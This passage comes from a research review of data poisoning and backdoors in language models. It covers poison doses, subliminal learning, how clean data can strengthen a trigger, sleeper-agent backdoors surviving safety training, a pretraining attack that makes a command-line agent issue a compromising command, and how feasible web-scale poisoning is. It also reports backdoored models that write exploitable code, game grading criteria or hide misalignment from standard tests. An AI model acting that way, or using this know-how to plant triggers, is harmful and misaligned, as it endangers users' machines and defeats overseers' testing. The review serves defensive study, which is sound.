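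### What could reconcile the two results

Model size can account for only part of the difference. Wei and colleagues also found that, on the larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. Growing the model and the corpus together would hide some of the dilution, as it may have done in the main poisoning experiments. But Souly and colleagues also saw no clear dilution in their smaller models when they changed only the amount of data. They varied it fourfold, nearly as much as the fivefold range in Hubble.

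The number of copies may matter more than their share. Most of the inserted texts in Hubble appeared 16 times or fewer, while a working backdoor used 250 poisoned documents. Wei and colleagues tested whether the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had a loss on a biography that could be used to tell if the biography was in its training data. On this test, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

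| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even in the larger corpus, 64 copies of a text had an unmistakable effect on the model's loss. Dilution can have a clear effect while a model has only partly learned something, and almost none once it has had enough exposures. The formula fitted to the Llama backdoors follows the same pattern, with the amount of clean data mattering at 20 poisoned examples but hardly at all at 50. However, reciting a text requires much more learning than an unmistakable change in loss, so dilution could still reduce exact recall well beyond 64 copies.

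The texts also differ in how much they share with clean data. A biography consists of common words in familiar patterns, and clean documents constantly change the weights that predict names, towns and universities. Wei and colleagues found dilution even though they had removed documents that matched the inserted texts. A model can therefore lose what it has learned about a phrase even when that exact phrase is absent from clean data. A backdoor may survive better because the model only has to detect one distinctive phrase and switch to something it can already do, such as producing random tokens or German. To recite a passage, the model has to keep hundreds of specific predictions intact.

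Variety may also help. The 250 poisoned documents contained different text and different gibberish, and shared only the trigger and the general behaviour. The main Hubble models were trained on exact copies. When Wei and colleagues used paraphrased biographies instead, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone, at least for the most frequently inserted people. Training on paraphrased test questions didn't help it answer the originals, though. The researchers trained these paraphrase models only on the smaller corpus, so it is unknown whether a larger corpus dilutes varied examples less than identical ones.

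No published experiment has put backdoors and ordinary passages into the same models. An experiment that did so, using one model size and corpora that differ in size by a factor of 100 instead of 4 or 5, would separate most of these possibilities. If a larger corpus weakened recall of the passages but not the backdoor, the trigger or the simplicity of the behaviour would probably explain the difference. If it weakened both, the finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough would be an approximation that holds only over a limited range of corpus sizes.

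## Does clean data weaken a backdoor or help it form?

Clean data can weaken a backdoor or help it form. In the constant-count experiments, adding more clean data made little difference. Other studies found that it can prevent a backdoor, tie one more closely to its trigger, or be necessary for one to form. The effect depends largely on how the clean examples differ from the poisoned ones. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect until the researchers diluted them with 100,000 clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

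### How lists of numbers can carry a preference

Several of these experiments use subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers. They then train a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. Afterwards, the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

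Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that pushes its output towards a trait:

v = average of (activations with the trait instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

The shift along v makes the teacher favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers shifts its own activations in a similar direction, so it also comes to favour owls. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, students trained on the resulting lists acquired almost none of the trait.

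The link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, which would explain why the effect mostly requires a teacher and student that started as the same model. For example, vectors taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting lists that Qwen had written. The theory also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding v never produced the preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

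Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They found that the effect was usually strongest when these matrices had an intermediate rank (roughly, how complex a change they allow), and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

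The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One set of student models learned a preference for wolves from examples that all began with Qwen's default system prompt, which became an unintended trigger. With that prompt, up to 50.4% of their answers mentioned wolves, compared with about 13% with an empty prompt and 8.9% before training.

### A German backdoor that needed clean data

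Clarke and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for a fuller version of the experiment in which Gemma had learned from lists of numbers to answer in German. The teacher, given the German instruction, wrote the poisoned lists for a user with a particular first name. The original model, without the instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of poisoned and clean lists, then asked them ten everyday questions.

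| Training data | Training steps | German answers when the trigger name appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | About 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 7,820 | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 8,210 | 72.0% |

The model trained on the mixture never answered in German when the prompt contained a different name or no name. The second and third rows rule out the simplest explanations for why the mixture worked, that training lasted longer or that the model saw more lists.

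With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. It was zero when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned. The height of the peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same share. The backdoor also formed without repetition, as models that saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists once each answered in German 84.0% of the time.

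Clean data could not fully replace poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 gave a success rate of 18%, and 1,500 gave one of 70%.

### Bird names, digits and misaligned answers

A backdoor carried by number lists is unusual, so Clarke and colleagues also tried settings without subliminal learning. One used the obsolete bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona. They added a user name to each of 600 requests answered with an obsolete name. The clean examples had other user names and were answered with still-current names from the same 1838 book.

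Models trained on the poisoned examples alone showed the persona in at most 10% of answers to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised that rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it. When the researchers kept Gemma's training steps and total number of examples the same but poisoned only 100 of the examples, the rate was 7.7%.

These percentages are probably too high because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the answers it had counted and found a coherent persona in 55.5%. Many of the others contained only scattered archaic details. Even those details appeared only in answers to the trigger name, so the backdoor itself is not in doubt.

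The effect also appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers first trained it normally, then fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a small mark and the false label 7, along with unmarked, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they tested it on marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which it had not seen in training, it labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When the fine-tuning data also included 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, it labelled 60.5% of the marked test digits as 7, and almost never made this mistake on unmarked digits.

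Every digit run had 1,500 steps, so adding clean digits reduced the number of times the network saw each poisoned digit from about 38 to about 8, yet the backdoor became stronger.

A fourth experiment involved a harmful trait. Developers sometimes use an inoculation prompt, which explicitly requests an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unprompted later. Clarke and colleagues paired such a prompt with examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, regardless of the proportion that were clean.

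When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% were poisoned, the figure was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. This effect is much smaller than the others, and the figures are slightly high because the researchers reported each run at its worst point in training.

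### Which clean examples and training methods work

When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from all the number lists, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where the backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time.

The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones.

| Behaviour on triggered prompts | Closely matched clean data | Less similar clean data |
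|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 33.6% | 0% (general instructions) |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 60.1% (modern names of the same birds) | At most 0.5% (general instructions) |
| Misaligned answers | 15.7% | 6.0–9.7% (four common data sets) |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 60.5% | 6.2% (more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s) |

The German figures come from a smaller mixture of 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists. When general instructions replaced half of the clean lists, the success rate fell to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data therefore weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it, as long as some matching data remained.

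The training algorithm also mattered. Gemma learned the German backdoor when trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and showed it in 88–98% of answers, but it did not learn the backdoor with plain SGD at any of three learning rates. Blank and colleagues had earlier found that SGD does not transmit traits subliminally. A few weights with very large gradients dominate its updates and obscure a small but consistent push along the steering vector. Adam's rescaling lets that push accumulate. In the bird experiment, SGD did transmit some of the persona, but about equally for all names. Clarke and colleagues caution that the SGD runs may not have trained for long enough.

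Their results only partly support the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. When they trained all of Gemma's weights on an equal mixture of 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists, all nine models learned to answer the trigger name in German. Six later stopped completely, but none of the nine LoRA models did. The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact.

### A regression model of the effect

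In the poisoned number lists, the trigger name and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so nothing in those lists distinguishes which of them should lead to German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links German to the task, because the task is a much stronger feature than a name. Everyday questions don't involve number lists, so German never appears in the answers. Clean lists contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor.

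They formalise this with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. The formula uses these quantities:

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- θ is the amount of the trait in a poisoned example. Clean examples have none.
- t and g are the amounts that the fitted model attributes to the task and to the trigger.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
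- a and c are the penalties on t and g, expressed as numbers of examples. A strong feature needs only a small coefficient and so incurs a small penalty, which makes a much smaller than c.

Leaving out random noise, which averages to zero, the model chooses t and g to minimise

n_p(θ − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, and the second is the error on clean ones, where any trait attributed to the task is a mistake. The other two terms are the penalties. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

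n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)·t

n_p(θ − t − g) = c·g

The left sides are equal, so t = c·g / (a + q·n_c). The second equation also gives the part of the trait that remains unexplained, θ − t − g = c·g / n_p. The trigger's part, the task's part and the unexplained part must add up to θ:

θ = g × [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

An everyday question that contains the trigger name activates only the trigger's part. The share of the trait that appears is therefore

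L = g/θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, the trait divides up as follows:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Clarke and colleagues chose the values of a and c for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. They also assume only that the success rate rises with L, not that L equals it.

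L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so too few poisoned examples will always fail to implant the backdoor. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) has no effect. When the total number of examples is fixed, L peaks at a poisoned share of about √q / (1 + √q), which is one half for perfectly matched clean data (q = 1) and less otherwise.

L also levels off, rising only from 0.69 to 0.76 as clean examples increase from 10,000 to 100,000. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from adding clean data, since even their smallest fine-tuning data sets already contained English answers or refusals to contrast with the poison.

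Two measurements support the idea that a model trained only on poison learns the trait as part of the task. The digit network trained without clean 0s to 4s labelled 83.5% of unmarked digits from 0 to 4 as 7. Clarke and colleagues also compared the activations of two fine-tuned Qwen models with those of the original. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists, activations had shifted slightly towards German on all prompts, by 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, they had shifted by 600 units with the trigger name and hardly at all with other names. An explicit instruction to answer in German shifts them by 736 units.

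### What the regression leaves unexplained

With no clean data, L stays below a / (a + c), or about 3% in the example, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Yet enough poisoned data can implant a backdoor by itself. Gemma's average success rate at its best point in training was 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and 100% with 200,000. Qwen also learned the backdoor from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when the researchers added the trigger name after the teacher had written the lists. The regression cannot represent that difference.

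According to the formula, increasing both poisoned and clean data should always strengthen the backdoor. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, students trained on about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists gave misaligned answers 70% of the time. After training on 150,000 of each, the rate was 26%.

The regression also doesn't account for batches, which seem to matter when poison is scarce. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the best runs reached 24% with 25,000 clean lists but only 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poison. Smaller batches weakened the backdoor. With 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave no German answers, although poison then appeared in more training steps. This conflicts with the suggestion that a backdoor mainly needs a certain number of poisoned steps.

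But scarcity within batches doesn't always prevent a backdoor from forming. With 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones, the backdoor still formed, even though there was on average only one poisoned list for every two batches. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked even when they were hundreds of steps apart. The two settings may differ because a number list carries only a faint trace of German, whereas a document that switches to gibberish demonstrates the behaviour directly.

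The evidence for homeopathic learning is also limited in scale. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of their own work, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report the effect in small models fine-tuned on data sets they constructed. They haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Even so, the results show that a developer can't always show that data is harmless by training a model on it alone.

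### Clean data that ties a behaviour to its trigger

More often, the poison can teach the behaviour by itself, and clean data confines it to inputs with the trigger. When the digit network trained on poison alone, it misread most 0s to 4s with or without the mark. Adding clean digits corrected its reading of the unmarked ones, but it still read nearly all the marked ones as 7. Clarke and colleagues also report that when Betley's group taught a persona with 90 examples, the persona appeared even without the trigger. When the group added 3,000 benign examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

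Clean data can make a bad behaviour harder to find by limiting it to prompts that contain a particular cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing the bad data with benign data. The treated models looked normal in standard tests but could still be as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when the cue was present. A developer who relied on those tests would wrongly conclude that dilution had solved the problem.

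The balance of poisoned and clean data can therefore matter even where the number of poisoned examples decides whether a model learns the behaviour. In 161 fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, no model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples developed a backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data. Among the models that learned the behaviour, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones kept it tied to the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

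### When the poisoned share matters

Clean data can block a trait that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study of ordinary subliminal learning by Simon Schrodi and others, in which replacing 25% of the number lists with lists from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the trait. Nothing in the prompts distinguished the clean lists from the poisoned ones, so the two directly contradicted each other.

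The regression gives a similar result if the trigger is left out. Minimising n_p(θ − t)² + (a + q·n_c)·t² gives

t/θ = n_p / (n_p + a + q·n_c)

With perfectly matched clean data and a small a, the formula gives almost exactly the poison rate. On this reasoning, the poisoned share determines the outcome when clean and poisoned prompts look the same, and the number of poisoned examples matters more when a trigger separates them. The formula underestimates the dilution that Schrodi's group found, since it implies that about three quarters of the trait would remain. A trait may have to reach a certain strength before it appears in a model's answers.

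The share of poisoned data may also matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when the attack uses a trigger. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who marked harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contained a trigger.

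Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, was enough to cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%. Passing the backdoor on to the language model took far more, about 5% of the data or roughly 2,100 examples, for Llama 2 models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The annotator can't write the answers used in the second stage, so the language model has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them. More poisoned prompts give the language model more chances to do so and make the reward model more confident in its wrong judgements.

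Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts used in training, counting repeats. Two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and the data set was always the same size, so a higher share also meant more distinct poisoned examples. The result fits equally well with the explanation that a backdoor needs at least about 2,000 distinct poisoned examples. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the poisoned examples fixed while adding clean preference data.

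## Do small numbers still suffice for complex behaviours and after post-training?

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive post-training, but so far a few hundred documents have been enough only for simple behaviours. When Hu and colleagues tried to make an AI agent issue a harmful command, 250 poisoned documents had no measurable effect and 2,500 had very little. Their most successful attack used roughly half a million documents and worked in about half of attempts.

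### Early tests of survival

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others built backdoored models, then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one model that wrote secure or exploitable code depending on the year stated in the prompt. When the prompt contained the trigger year, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at telling the real trigger from similar phrases. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can look safe in tests while the backdoor remains.

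That experiment is weak evidence of what outsiders could do. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's group planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Few attackers have such access to a model's training.

Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data, where it made up 0.1% of the total. For each of four planted behaviours, they trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training.

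| Planted behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written extraction attack did |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false claim, with no trigger | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

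The gibberish backdoor also survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%.

The dose and the training were the same for all four behaviours, so the behaviour itself clearly matters. Harmful compliance may have failed because safety training directly opposes it, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training discourages a model from answering a strange trigger with gibberish. The models may also have been too weak to learn harmful compliance in the first place. They had trained on only about 5% as much text as their full versions, and with the trigger present they often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

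### A harmful command in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour with more serious consequences and put their models through longer post-training. They studied command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by writing commands for a computer to execute. The planted behaviour was to issue one fixed command that would compromise the user's machine.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then trained the models on only clean data, starting with more than 140,000 fine-tuning examples, about half of them command-line tasks, followed by 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and finally 200 command-line tasks with reinforcement learning.

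The study used an everyday trigger, which can occur naturally in a user's request, and a rare trigger, which practically never occurs in ordinary text. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its 32 replies contains the harmful command. The appendix also gives the share of individual replies that contain the command, which is much lower.

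| Parameters | Everyday trigger: at least 1 hit in 32 | Everyday trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: at least 1 hit in 32 | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The figures are averages after all post-training, with the range across the three runs in brackets. They come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The content of the documents can matter as much as the amount, since with the other kind, at the same dose, the largest model reached only 3.2% for the everyday trigger and 0.0% for the rare one, even with 32 attempts.

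Models trained on the same corpus without the poisoned documents never produced the command, so it came from the poison. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies when the trigger was absent. Their average score on general benchmarks was within one percentage point of the clean models'.

Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. With the everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% after pretraining, although individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and barely changed during the later stages. With the rare trigger, it rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after fine-tuning and ended at 10.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses, so the behaviour has little chance to appear. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could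 miss the backdoor.

The rare trigger was the weaker of the two, although it should have been the stronger if backdoors form easily because clean text doesn't contain the trigger. But the comparison doesn't show which trigger a model learns more easily, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The everyday trigger came with set-up requests, to which a command of this general kind is a fairly natural reply. The rare trigger came with an unrelated task that had its own correct answer, so the planted command had to compete with that answer.

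### What one hit in 32 attempts means

Hu and colleagues chose the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance p of success, the two measures would be related by

chance of at least one hit in 32 = 1 − (1 − p)^32

In one run with the rare trigger, 3.96% of single attempts produced the command. By the formula, 73% of prompts should then have produced it at least once over repeated attempts, but only 20.0% did. The successes must have been concentrated on those prompts, which produced the command in about one reply in five.

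Retrying a request that has already failed several times therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. Some requests are also much riskier than the single-attempt average implies. Neither measure gives the risk to a real user, which depends on how often the agent meets the trigger and in what kinds of task.

### Smaller doses

To find how little poisoned data was enough, Hu and colleagues reduced the amount used to train the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. They trained each version once.

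| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | At least 1 hit in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The paper gives document counts for the two lower doses. The count for the highest dose is an estimate based on the same average document length, about 200 tokens.

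With 2,500 documents, the model issued the command in about 22 of 32,000 replies, on about 14 prompts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor had evidently survived. The rate was slightly lower with 20 times as many documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between single runs. The effect was small at both doses, and these results don't show that fewer documents work better.

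The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to implant the gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly as many as the 2,500 documents that Hu and colleagues used for a harmful command. The difference in document counts therefore doesn't show that a harmful command needs at least ten times as much poison. With similar numbers of poisoned tokens, the gibberish backdoor had a strong average effect, while the command appeared in fewer than one reply in a thousand.

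Post-training is probably not the main reason for the difference in results, although Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any post-training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training with about a million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Hu and colleagues used ten times as much poison at their middle dose, in a corpus of the same size, yet the command hardly ever appeared. This suggests that the behaviour matters a lot. A gibberish backdoor succeeds with almost any random output, whereas the agent has to produce one exact command in the middle of a task that calls for a different one.

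We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from complexity, because the studies also used different triggers, documents, models and measures of success. Complexity is also hard to define here, because one fixed command contains less information than many ordinary answers. A controlled test would plant several behaviours in the same model with the same trigger and dose, but nobody has published one for pretraining. Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that harder behaviours need larger doses. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples to plant a hidden harmful action reliably.

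Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the final success rate was zero every time. A model with no successes on about 1,000 prompts could still be vulnerable to as many as about 0.3% of prompts. The researchers reported these runs only after fine-tuning and the later stages, so the results don't show whether the backdoor failed to form or formed and then disappeared.

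### Corpora that grow with the model

The main experiment used the same corpus for every model size. In the runs with smaller doses, the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 40 billion for the next and 100 billion for the largest. These runs are closer to those of Souly and colleagues, who also gave larger models more text. The table shows the final success rates with 32 attempts, and a dash marks combinations that the researchers didn't test.

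| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 250 | Everyday | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | Rare | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | Everyday | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000 | Rare | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The last row doesn't fit any of three simple explanations. If a fixed number of documents had the same effect at every scale, the row should be roughly level. If the poison rate decided the outcome, the smallest model should have been the most vulnerable, since the 50,000 documents made up 0.07% of its data, compared with 0.025% and 0.01% for the others. If larger models were always easier to poison, the 4-billion-parameter model should have had the highest value in the row.

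The figure of 20.8% is surprisingly high, because the same size of model reached at most 9.4% in the main experiment with the rare trigger, where it saw about ten times as many poisoned documents. It also trained on more clean text there, 100 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, which may have weakened the backdoor. But results varied so much between seeds that the gap could also be due to chance. Each cell in the table is a single run, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute a constant count for complex behaviours, though they do show that the count for this behaviour isn't 250.

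### Are larger models harder to clean?

In the main experiment, success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same text with the same poison, so a larger corpus can't explain the trend. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at keeping a rare association through post-training. They expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't tested this. Their post-training was also much smaller in scale than a commercial developer's.

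Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a planted preference. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. Without poison, the models preferred the chosen company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a 0.1% dose of poison added to that rate.

| Parameters | Added after pretraining | Added after fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
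|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison rate was fixed and the corpus grew with the model, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, but it kept less of the effect.

Both findings may be right, because the behaviours differ. A preference for a company has no trigger, and Graf and colleagues measured it as a shift in probabilities, not as an action. Their poison for each pair of companies repeated the same 40 questions and answers many times, which may have taught a pattern that fine-tuning could easily displace. The effects after fine-tuning were small, and the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. Zhang and colleagues had also trained every model size on the same amount of text with the same poison rate. Larger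 models were more likely to leak their prompts, but the other three behaviours showed no clear pattern with size.

### Could enough poison reach a real corpus?

These experiments placed the poison directly in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an outside attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the documents in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected ordinary protections, such as limits on the rate of editing, to keep a real attacker well below these shares.

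They also estimated that an outsider could control at least 0.01% of each of ten large image collections. When they replaced only 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of a collection of about 400 million, the resulting model misclassified the target image 60% of the time.

The effect of an attacker reaching 6.5% of Wikipedia depends on how much of a language model's training data comes from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues put its share at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, and calculated that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of the whole corpus, which is more than the share they poisoned in their experiments. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3 corpus, according to Graf and colleagues. The same 6.5% would then be about 0.004% of documents, which is still about 44,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

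Graf and colleagues looked at the wider web. They estimated the chance that text aimed at a randomly chosen web page would end up in a training corpus by multiplying three shares:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first is the share of pages where an outsider could place text, the second is the share of placed text that survives extraction from the page, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, and about 38 million to get 50,000. The number of poisoned documents a behaviour requires therefore greatly affects how practical an attack is. The estimate comes from simulated insertions and one open data pipeline. Websites' own protections might lower it, and commercial developers may filter differently.

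It takes few documents to implant gibberish, but having a language model rewrite web text before training erases the gibberish. Planted claims are harder to remove this way. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting preserved the meaning of about two thirds of them.

### Documented cases

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider using pretraining documents to plant a triggered backdoor in a deployed language model. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for signs that anyone had used one of their attacks, and found none. They also knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set at the time.

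A later entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors for large models. Its summary names no affected model and gives no test of a backdoor. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda, and that popular chatbots have cited its sites. These citations don't show that the network poisoned a model's training data, because a chatbot can cite a page it finds through a web search without any change to its weights.

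The closest thing to a known case is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text online that later allowed users to bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Outsiders can't confirm that this was a backdoor because they can't compare the model with a version trained without that text, so it is hard to rule out that the same prompt would have worked anyway. A backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows would be even harder to discover, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

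## Can developers limit poisoning without losing rare knowledge?

Developers can only partly limit poisoning without losing rare knowledge. Training methods that limit the effect of each example also make it harder for a model to learn rare facts, and their formal guarantee offers no useful protection against 250 poisoned documents. Filters, searches for triggers and checks on deployed models do less harm to rare knowledge, but each has failed in some tests. Several also need something a developer may not have, such as a clean model for comparison.

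### Limiting the effect of each example

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training example can change the result of training. It was designed to protect the people described in the data, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve with a few examples. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) therefore studied it as a defence against poisoning.

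Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If O is the set of all models with a particular backdoor, the formula limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance that training produces one of them. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.
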